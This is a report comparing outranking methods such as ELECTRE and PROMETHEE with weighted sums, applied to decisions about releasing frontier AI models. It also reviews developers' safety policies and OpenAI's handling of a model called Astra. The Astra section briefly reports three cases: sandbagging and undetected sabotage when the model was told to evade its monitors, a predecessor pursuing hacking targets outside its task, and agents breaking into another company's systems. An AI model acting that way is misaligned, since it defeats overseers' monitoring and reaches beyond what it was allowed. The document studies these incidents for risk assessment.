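# Veto thresholds and outranking methods for deciding on the release of frontier AI models

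## Release decisions, thresholds and outranking methods

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Once a company has trained one, it must decide who may use it. It can open the model to everyone, offer it only to vetted users, keep it for internal work, or hold it back until better safeguards are ready. Each of these is a release option, and choosing one is a release decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists similar options: deployment, delay, restriction or additional safeguards. It notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do so. Internal use should therefore be treated as a release option with its own risks.

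Developers judge these options on several criteria, scoring every option on each one. The criteria conflict because general release brings the most benefit to users and the most revenue, but also puts the model within reach of people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Delay reduces that danger, but each week of it deprives users of some benefit and the company of some revenue. Since no option scores best on every criterion, the developer needs a rule for combining the criteria.

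Outranking methods, which French operations researchers began to develop in the 1960s, compare options in pairs and can let one very bad result block an option that most criteria favour. Separately, AI companies began in 2023 to adopt if-then commitments, which are promises to have named safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability.

### Compensation in a weighted sum

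The most familiar way to combine criteria is to score each option on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Suppose a developer is choosing between general release and access for vetted users. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Criterion | Weight | General release | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | 0.3 | 95 | 60 |
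| Revenue | 0.2 | 95 | 55 |
| Learning from real use | 0.2 | 90 | 60 |
| Protection against biological misuse | 0.3 | 10 | 80 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **68.5** | **65.0** |

General release wins despite scoring only 10 on protection against biological misuse, even though no criterion in the table has a larger weight. It would still win with a score of zero, by 65.5 to 65.

Compensation means that a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, illustrate it with two countries and two indicators. One country scores 0.5 on both indicators and the other scores 1.0 and 0.0, so both average 0.5. They describe the weighted sum as fully compensatory, because it lets any deficit be offset at a fixed rate.

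The developer could reverse the result in the table by giving misuse a weight above one third, provided the other three weights keep their proportions. But in a weighted sum, criteria trade off at the same rate along the whole scale. At a weight of 0.4, a gain of a little under seven points on each of the other criteria offsets a ten-point loss of misuse protection, whether protection falls from 95 to 85 or from 15 to 5. A weight high enough to stop the dangerous release may also make the developer give up a lot on the other criteria for a trivial difference in misuse protection between two safe releases.

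Changing the formula helps more. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, puts vetted access ahead by about 64 to 48. The United Nations' Human Development Index uses a geometric mean for a similar reason. da Silva Vieira and colleagues class the geometric mean as partially compensatory, because a deeper deficit takes a larger improvement elsewhere to offset, but can still be offset unless the score is exactly zero. Only their third class, the non-compensatory rules, which include vetoes, stops improvements elsewhere from lifting an option above what its limiting score allows.

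Compensation is sometimes reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues cite an established principle in risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or larger reduction in others. They leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a frontier model unacceptable as a whole. The case for a veto depends on the answer. If a large enough medical benefit could justify a serious rise in the risk of a biological attack, then a weighted sum whose weights reflect that trade-off is the right method, and a veto discards information.

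### The outranking idea

Bernard Roy, a French mathematician, ran into the same problem as a consultant at SEMA, which had a technique called MARSAN for helping firms choose new lines of business. *Bernard Roy* (Bouyssou and Vanderpooten, 2019), a biographical article by two of his former doctoral students, describes how it worked. Analysts rated each prospective activity on 48 dimensions, turned the qualitative ratings into numbers "more or less arbitrarily", and computed a weighted sum. Small advantages on several dimensions could then cancel a major weakness on another, which the consultants thought undesirable. The arbitrary numbers also strongly influenced the result.

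Roy's replacement method was ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality". According to *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005), Roy devised it in 1965 and presented it in Rome that July. A SEMA research report followed in 1966, and a journal article in 1968 made the method widely known.

ELECTRE compares options in pairs, testing the statement "a is at least as good as b", rather than giving each option an overall score. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* reports Roy's definition, under which a outranks b when there are enough arguments for that statement and "no essential reason to refute" it. ELECTRE tests the first condition, concordance, by checking that the criteria supporting the statement hold a sufficient share of the total weight. It tests the second, non-discordance, by checking that no other criterion opposes the statement too strongly. A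 veto threshold sets how large a difference on one criterion must be for that criterion alone to defeat the statement.

Bouyssou compares the first test to a vote. A criterion's weight is its number of votes, and the method never multiplies it by a score. Stretching or relabelling a scale therefore doesn't change the vote as long as the options stay in the same order on it. This answers the complaint about MARSAN's arbitrary numbers. For the veto, someone must still judge what counts as a large gap.

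In the table, three criteria with 70% of the weight support the statement that general release is at least as good as vetted access. If the developer requires 60%, the statement passes the first test, but it fails the second if the veto threshold for misuse protection is 50 points, because the gap is 70. The reverse statement, that vetted access is at least as good as general release, fails the first test because only misuse protection supports it, with 30% of the weight. Neither option outranks the other, so the method classes them as incomparable rather than selecting the safer one.

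Roy (1991), in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, accepts that two options can be incomparable. In one example, option b scores between 46 and 55 on all five criteria, while option d scores 90 on three and 10 on two. An equal-weight average puts d ahead, 58 to 51.6. In Roy's view, without further information, neither "d is at least as good as b" nor the reverse seems acceptable. The hesitation may come from imprecise data, from conflicts in the decision-maker's own mind, or from "the decision-maker" being a vaguely defined body. All three are plausible in a company deciding whether to release a model.

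The company must still do something, though, and an outranking relation may not yield a clear recommendation. The relation can be incomplete, as in the table, or intransitive, meaning that a may outrank b, and b outrank c, without a outranking c. Bouyssou concedes that getting from such a relation to a recommendation is "not an easy task" and takes further techniques. An additive score always gives a full ranking, but it requires a more detailed analysis than outranking does of how much of each criterion is worth how much of every other.

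Figueira and colleagues, who write as developers of ELECTRE, say when the bargain is worth taking. There should be at least three criteria, and at least one of four further conditions should hold:

- some scores only put options in order, so that differences between them mean little;
- the criteria are too unlike to share one scale;
- the decision-maker rejects compensation;
- small differences on a criterion do not matter singly but may matter when they accumulate.

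A release decision arguably meets all four conditions. Experts often rate misuse risk as low, medium or high. Revenue and biosecurity have no common unit, and a gap of one or two points between test results may be noise.

### ELECTRE and PROMETHEE

ELECTRE became a family of methods because SEMA's clients and later users brought different questions. The original version helps choose one option from a set. ELECTRE II was developed for advertising planners who wanted to rank magazines and newspapers. ELECTRE IV, which uses no weights, came out of work on the Paris metro. ELECTRE TRI sorts options into predefined classes and draws on earlier work for a bank that had to accept or refuse firms' loan applications. The first method already had a non-discordance condition, but Figueira and colleagues credit the veto threshold itself to a later, "unofficial" version.

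The other large family is PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans conceived in Brussels in 1982, according to the methods' website, *PROMETHEE & GAIA*. PROMETHEE also compares options in pairs. It converts each difference on a criterion into a degree of preference, weights these degrees, and balances the case for each option against the case against it. PROMETHEE I can leave options unranked, while PROMETHEE II ranks them all. *How to select and how to rank projects*, by Brans, Vincke and Mareschal, presents simplicity as one of PROMETHEE's main features and says that a decision-maker can easily set its parameters because each has an economic meaning.

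Standard PROMETHEE has no veto, which is the important difference for release decisions. A criterion can count against an option by at most its full weight, however bad the score. On the simplest setting, where any difference counts as a full preference, general release would win in the table by 0.7 to 0.3. Some extensions add a veto, but a developer who expected every outranking method to block terrible options would be wrong about standard PROMETHEE. Roy even held that the relations behind PROMETHEE are not, strictly speaking, outranking relations, though most of the literature classes them as such.

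### If-then commitments

AI developers came to their own blocking rule in a different way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's graded safety levels are modeled on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and they require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

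Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's explicit promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

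An if-then commitment resembles a veto in that revenue and user benefit do not excuse a developer from the commitment once the model has crossed the threshold. But a veto threshold applies to the gap between two options on one criterion, while a capability threshold, the usual trigger of an if-then commitment, applies to the model alone. A model has the same abilities whether ten vetted laboratories or ten million people use it, so the trigger by itself cannot distinguish between those two options. The resulting safeguards may distinguish between them if they include limits on access. If several options satisfy the safeguards, the commitment does not determine which to choose.

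Capability thresholds are also only a proxy for risk, because they concern what a model could help someone do and leave out much of what determines whether anyone will. Ziosi and colleagues contrast them with aviation in the United States, which limits the likelihood of harm directly: the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

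### Multi-criteria methods for decisions about AI

Little published work applies formal multi-criteria methods to release decisions. Ziosi and colleagues list several methods for choosing between deployment options, including cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and multi-criteria analysis, and call their suitability for frontier AI "largely untested". They are more critical of cost-benefit analysis, which deals poorly with the unquantifiable harms and deep uncertainty that frontier developers face.

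The closest related work is in AI ethics and procurement. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems for medical diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 4. The first scores 4 on accuracy and 2 on both privacy and fairness, while the second scores 3 on accuracy and 4 on both privacy and fairness. The second system has the higher weighted sum in four of five clinical settings, and the first is ahead only in emergency medicine, by 3.4 to 3.3. Before calculating these sums, however, the framework excludes options that violate minimum constraints on values such as dignity and justice.

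That two-step design is a serious alternative to outranking. In the release example, a floor of 20 points on misuse protection would remove general release and leave vetted access as the only candidate, so there would be no incomparability to resolve. The design uses a weighted sum because people without technical training can follow it. The paper acknowledges that outranking methods may do better where values have no common measure, and leaves ELECTRE and PROMETHEE to future work.

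Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) simulated a medical institution choosing among ten AI diagnostic models on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the models with five methods, including PROMETHEE, under four sets of criterion weights. A hospital that buys the wrong model can usually switch to another, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. PROMETHEE also has no veto, so the simulation could not show how a blocking rule behaves.

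Searches of the preprint literature found no paper that applies ELECTRE, PROMETHEE or any other outranking method to the release of a frontier model, and no frontier developer is known to use one. An outranking rule for release is therefore a proposal with no track record in AI. The applications Bouyssou lists in other fields include nuclear waste management in Belgium, thermal power plants in Algeria and high-voltage lines in France and Canada.

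## How frontier safety policies decide on a release now

An outranking rule for release would have to replace or work alongside the safety policies that developers already follow. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy in force, and all three policies start from capability thresholds. They differ in what the company must establish once a model has crossed a threshold and in who must agree before release.

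### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dated 15 April 2025, concerns severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, an event counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

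| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
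| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer at every OpenAI researcher's side | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model; for the first two abilities, also have safeguards against misuse before external release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

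The decision then runs as follows.

1. Staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. To avoid underestimating the model, staff give it the best available tools and test a version that almost never refuses.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside evaluators.
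3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways in which severe harm could follow from the proposed deployment. They match safeguards to each one, and report how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or different conditions of deployment.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

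The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and is not bound by test scores. When assessing safeguards, it considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. The list does not include revenue or benefit to users, so on paper a high score for benefit cannot make up for a low score for protection against misuse.

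The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain. Staff must decide case by case how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. The downsides of caution also affect decisions indirectly, because the Safety Advisory Group aims to recommend actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

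Limits on access count as safeguards. Staff can argue that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. A model that fails the test for general release can therefore still pass it for vetted users.

The instruction to "halt further development" is the closest the framework comes to a prohibition. OpenAI wrote it when it had no Critical model, and expected to update the framework before it had one. But a possibly Critical model was already in development on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "will evolve" the framework to bring its training and deployment safeguards together.

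OpenAI does not appear to have published the result. Searches found no new version, and none appears among the safety posts listed in OpenAI's newsroom between 7 October and 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, is an overview of safeguards from research to external release, with its own title and no version number. Version 2 is therefore the text to audit against, and the August and September posts are a guide to how OpenAI now applies it.

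### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Version 3.1 also has tracked capability levels, so the company looks at more than the abilities on the critical list. Google DeepMind may still release a model that reaches a level if the company judges the risk acceptable with its mitigations in place. Like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize," "acceptable" limits residual risk but leaves the company to decide where the limit lies.

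### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. For each threshold, it separates Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

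The policy has four thresholds:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- models that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to make new ones;
- models that people rely on heavily, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe;
- models that automate research, either by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

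Cyberattack is not on the list, although this ability delayed OpenAI's release of Astra in August. Two developers with different lists can thus reach different decisions about the same model before either has weighed any evidence.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry grows with the danger. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep at least its present protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, and expects these to meet the industry recommendation. For new weapons, it recommends that developers be able to keep out even well-funded attackers, with security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider set of uses. Anthropic can therefore comply with its policy by carrying out this plan, even if it doesn't meet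 the recommendation.

Anthropic decides whether to proceed on the basis of a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months and which covers all its public models and some internal ones. The report does not accompany each release, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Subject experts draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with power to appoint directors.

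In the report, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, then the overall risk. The report ends with a "risk-benefit determination", an explanation of whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks. Benefits can therefore compensate for risks, though without weights or scores. In the invented example of a model that scores 95 for benefit to users and 10 for protection against biological misuse, the two officers could approve general release if they thought the benefit large enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could not cite the benefit as a reason under its own criteria.

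Anthropic relies more on disclosure as a check. At least 200 employees see the full report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need. The trust can ask for a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. An auditor could therefore confirm that the right people signed a risk-benefit determination without assessing the risk.

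### Clauses on competitors and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company may argue that its own release makes little difference. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow this argument.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

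Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI normally required 80, and a rival released a comparable model with safeguards scoring 40. The duty to have stronger safeguards than the rival would allow any score above 40. Only OpenAI's own finding about overall risk would keep the requirement from falling that far, and the more dangerous the rival's release, the easier it is to argue that another release adds little risk.

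If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could otherwise approve alone. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', show how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's does not tie the company's safeguards to a rival's.

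Competitors can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts one much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

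"Highly capable" here covers only models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither promise of delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Under either company's policy, rivals' releases can change the release decision for a model even if the model itself stays the same. Anyone who includes a misuse criterion in a formal method has to decide whether its scores should also depend on rivals' releases.

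### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted because it was in doubt, although nobody had yet established that Astra was over the threshold.

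An earlier security breach also affected the timing. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of its precautions, takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

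Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt depends on how one reads its policy. The company restarted the large training run on 28 August, once it had new security requirements in place, and declared Astra Critical four days later. On a generous reading, it had specified its safeguards before it found that the model had crossed the threshold, so the duty to halt never arose. A stricter reader would object that smaller-scale work on a possibly Critical model had continued throughout August. Both readings are possible because the policy applies the halt to models at the Critical level but doesn't settle what happens while the company is determining whether a model has reached it. The policy also doesn't require OpenAI to publish a Critical standard before relying on it.

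OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account.

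In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking tests that included tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Filters and monitoring in the released product add further protection.

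These figures measure safeguards, and judging risk from them takes a further step. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of those requests got past the model itself. Residual risk depends on how many would also get past the other layers and how much harm would follow, and OpenAI's post gave no estimate of that risk. The post stated its conclusion as the company's belief and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

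Some of the evidence was less reassuring. Astra reasons in written steps that OpenAI's monitors read, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledged that this monitoring had become less reliable. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. On 9 September, a revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

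OpenAI weighed the loss of monitorability against Astra's better behaviour in other tests and went ahead with the release. That may well have been right, since most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which people had asked for it. But OpenAI let gains on other criteria offset a decline on one, even though its judgement looks non-compensatory from outside. A developer with a veto on monitorability would have had to decide beforehand how large a decline should stop a release.

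OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and restricted its use for cybersecurity work. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Ordinary users could use it to review code for security flaws but not to create exploits, Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

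OpenAI combined three release options in one decision. It delayed everything by a few weeks, made most functions generally available, and limited some to vetted users. The release began 27 days after the first public warning.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI opened the restricted functions to a wider group by introducing GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI rated the model Critical, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026),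 after rating its previous cyber model High.

Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are on the same side of the same threshold, but OpenAI safeguards them in nearly opposite ways. Astra is open to many people and refuses many requests. Because defenders need to try out attacks, OpenAI trains its cyber models to refuse less and instead controls who may use them. According to Shao, GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for simulated attacks, and the rest of that tier was to follow over the coming weeks. Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, gives access to Astra instead.

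Astra and GPT-6 Cyber differ much less in ability than in access. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, Astra scored 42.4% according to Android Central, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% according to Bot Mutiny. A policy based only on capability would have given little reason to treat them differently.

Other developers also limit some cyber functions to vetted users. Shao reports that Google offers approved defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails, and that Anthropic gives vetted users access to functions that its public models might block.

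### What crossing a threshold does

Under all three policies, crossing a threshold triggers work on safeguards and then a judgement about the remaining risk, but it seldom rules out release. The exceptions are OpenAI's halt for Critical models without specified safeguards and Anthropic's promises to delay in two competitive situations. Even in these cases, the developer decides when the condition for going ahead has been met. In the only test of OpenAI's halt so far, a staged release began two days after the Critical designation.

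Crossing a capability threshold starts an argument about safeguards, so calling the threshold a veto is misleading. In outranking methods, an argument about safeguards can lift a veto only if it changes the scores. If a developer's policy contains anything like a veto, it is the later finding that too much risk remains.

That finding also concerns one proposed deployment at a time. OpenAI asked whether it could release Astra with certain restrictions, and its framework did not require it to ask whether another month of access through Daybreak alone would have been better. Outranking would compare those options directly, but its veto depends on the gap between their scores. If general release scored 10 on protection against misuse and vetted access scored 15, a veto threshold of 50 would block neither, whereas a limit on residual risk could rule out both.

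### Legal requirements

California and the European Union now require thresholds of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they review the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But developers choose the thresholds and what to do when a model reaches them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities,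 including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

OpenAI (2026) addresses both texts in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, and Anthropic also keeps the statutory thresholds out of its main policy. An auditor therefore has to read two documents for each company, which may cover different risks. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, while its Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion.

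## Calculating whether one option outranks another

None of the three companies' policies sets out a formula for comparing two release options, but outranking methods have one that is short enough to work by hand. In a hypothetical example, planners choosing between two landfill sites score each from 0 to 100 on four criteria. Higher is always better, so a high noise score means a quiet site, and a high groundwater score means the waste is unlikely to reach drinking water.

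| Criterion | Weight | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.35 | 80 | 60 |
| Transport | 0.25 | 70 | 60 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 60 | 55 |
| Groundwater | 0.20 | 40 | 70 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **65.5** | **61.0** |

Site A is cheaper, easier to reach and a little quieter. Site B protects groundwater far better. The weighted sum favours A.

### ELECTRE I

ELECTRE I tests the statement "A is at least as good as B" first for concordance and then for a veto. A scores at least as high as B on cost, transport and noise, so the concordance is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.80. The planners must set a minimum beforehand, the concordance level, which serves the same purpose as the cutting level in later versions of ELECTRE. Roy considers values between 0.6 and 0.8 natural in practice, and the planners here use 0.7. Any level above 0.8 would require A to score at least as high as B on every criterion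 here, because the smallest weight is 0.2 and a lower score on even one criterion would reduce the concordance to 0.8 or less.

The planners set the veto threshold at 40 points on every criterion. A trails B by only 30 points on groundwater, so it passes both tests and outranks B. The reverse statement, "B is at least as good as A", fails the first test because only groundwater, with a weight of 0.20, supports it, so A wins the comparison.

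The first published version applied the same limit to the gap on every criterion. Figueira and colleagues explain that this only makes sense if all the scales have the same range. Separate veto thresholds let planners set 40 points for groundwater, a different figure for cost and none for noise. A written rule also has to specify what happens when the gap equals the threshold. Bouyssou blocks the statement in that case, whereas Roy blocks it only when the gap is larger.

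Both tests are all-or-nothing, so tiny changes in a score can reverse the result. If B's noise score were 60, equal to A's, noise would still support A and concordance would still be 0.80. At 61, noise would favor B instead, concordance would drop to 0.60, and A would no longer outrank B. Few noise forecasts are accurate to one point in a hundred. The veto test is just as abrupt. A groundwater score of 31 for A gives the same result as 40, but at 30 A no longer outranks B.

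### Partial support in ELECTRE III

ELECTRE III replaces these jumps with slopes. Each criterion has an indifference threshold q, the largest difference that planners ignore, and a preference threshold p, the smallest difference that they treat as a clear preference. In the example, q is 5, p is 15 and the veto threshold v is 40 on every criterion.

Take the statement "a is at least as good as b", and call the number of points by which a trails b on a criterion its shortfall. The criterion's support for the statement, known as partial concordance, is then:

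- 1 if the shortfall is no more than q, or if a is ahead;
- (p − shortfall) / (p − q) if the shortfall lies between q and p;
- 0 if the shortfall is p or more.

Total concordance, C, is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the criterion's weight. The table gives the working for both statements.

| Criterion | Weight | A's shortfall | Support for A over B | B's shortfall | Support for B over A |
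|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.35 | none | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Transport | 0.25 | none | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 0.20 | none | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Groundwater | 0.20 | 30 | 0 | none | 1 |
| **Concordance** | | | **0.80** | | **0.525** |

A's concordance is the same as before. B's has risen from 0.20 to 0.525, because its five-point shortfall on noise no longer counts against it and it loses only half of the transport criterion's weight for its ten-point shortfall there. Noise and transport can now partly support both statements, so the two concordance figures add up to more than 1.

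Roy admits that the straight line between q and p is a convention, but considers any other curve just as arbitrary and less simple. The line also allows a little of the compensation that outranking methods try to avoid. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, call the concordance index "locally compensatory" because a small gain on one criterion can offset a small loss on another between q and p.

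### Discordance and credibility

A criterion's opposition is also a matter of degree, measured by its discordance, d. Discordance is 0 when the shortfall is no more than p, (shortfall − p) / (v − p) when it is between p and v, and 1 when it is v or more. A's 30-point shortfall on groundwater gives a discordance of (30 − 15) / (40 − 15) = 0.60.

ELECTRE III then combines support and opposition into a single number between 0 and 1, the credibility of the statement. If no criterion's discordance exceeds C, credibility equals C. Each criterion whose discordance does exceed C reduces it by a further factor:

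credibility = C × (1 − d) / (1 − C), with one such fraction for every criterion where d is greater than C.

The discordance on groundwater (0.60) is below the concordance for "A is at least as good as B" (0.80), so the credibility of that statement stays at 0.80. For the reverse statement, B's 20-point shortfall on cost gives a discordance of 0.20, which is below the concordance of 0.525, so the credibility stays at 0.525.

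If a new survey lowers A's groundwater score from 40 to 33, the shortfall becomes 37 and discordance rises to (37 − 15) / 25 = 0.88. This exceeds the concordance of 0.80, so the credibility of A over B falls to 0.80 × (1 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.48. The credibility of B over A is still 0.525, because B already had full support on groundwater.

The fraction equals 1 when d equals C, so credibility doesn't jump as d rises past C. It equals 0 when d reaches 1, so a full veto reduces the statement's credibility to 0. The formula never divides by zero, because C can equal 1 only if no criterion has any discordance.

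In ELECTRE III, opposition has no effect up to a point and then a large one. A's credibility stays at 0.80 until its groundwater score drops below 35, then falls by 0.16 for every further point, reaching zero at 30. Because the veto's whole effect occurs within five points of a hundred-point scale, ELECTRE III is only slightly less abrupt than ELECTRE I.

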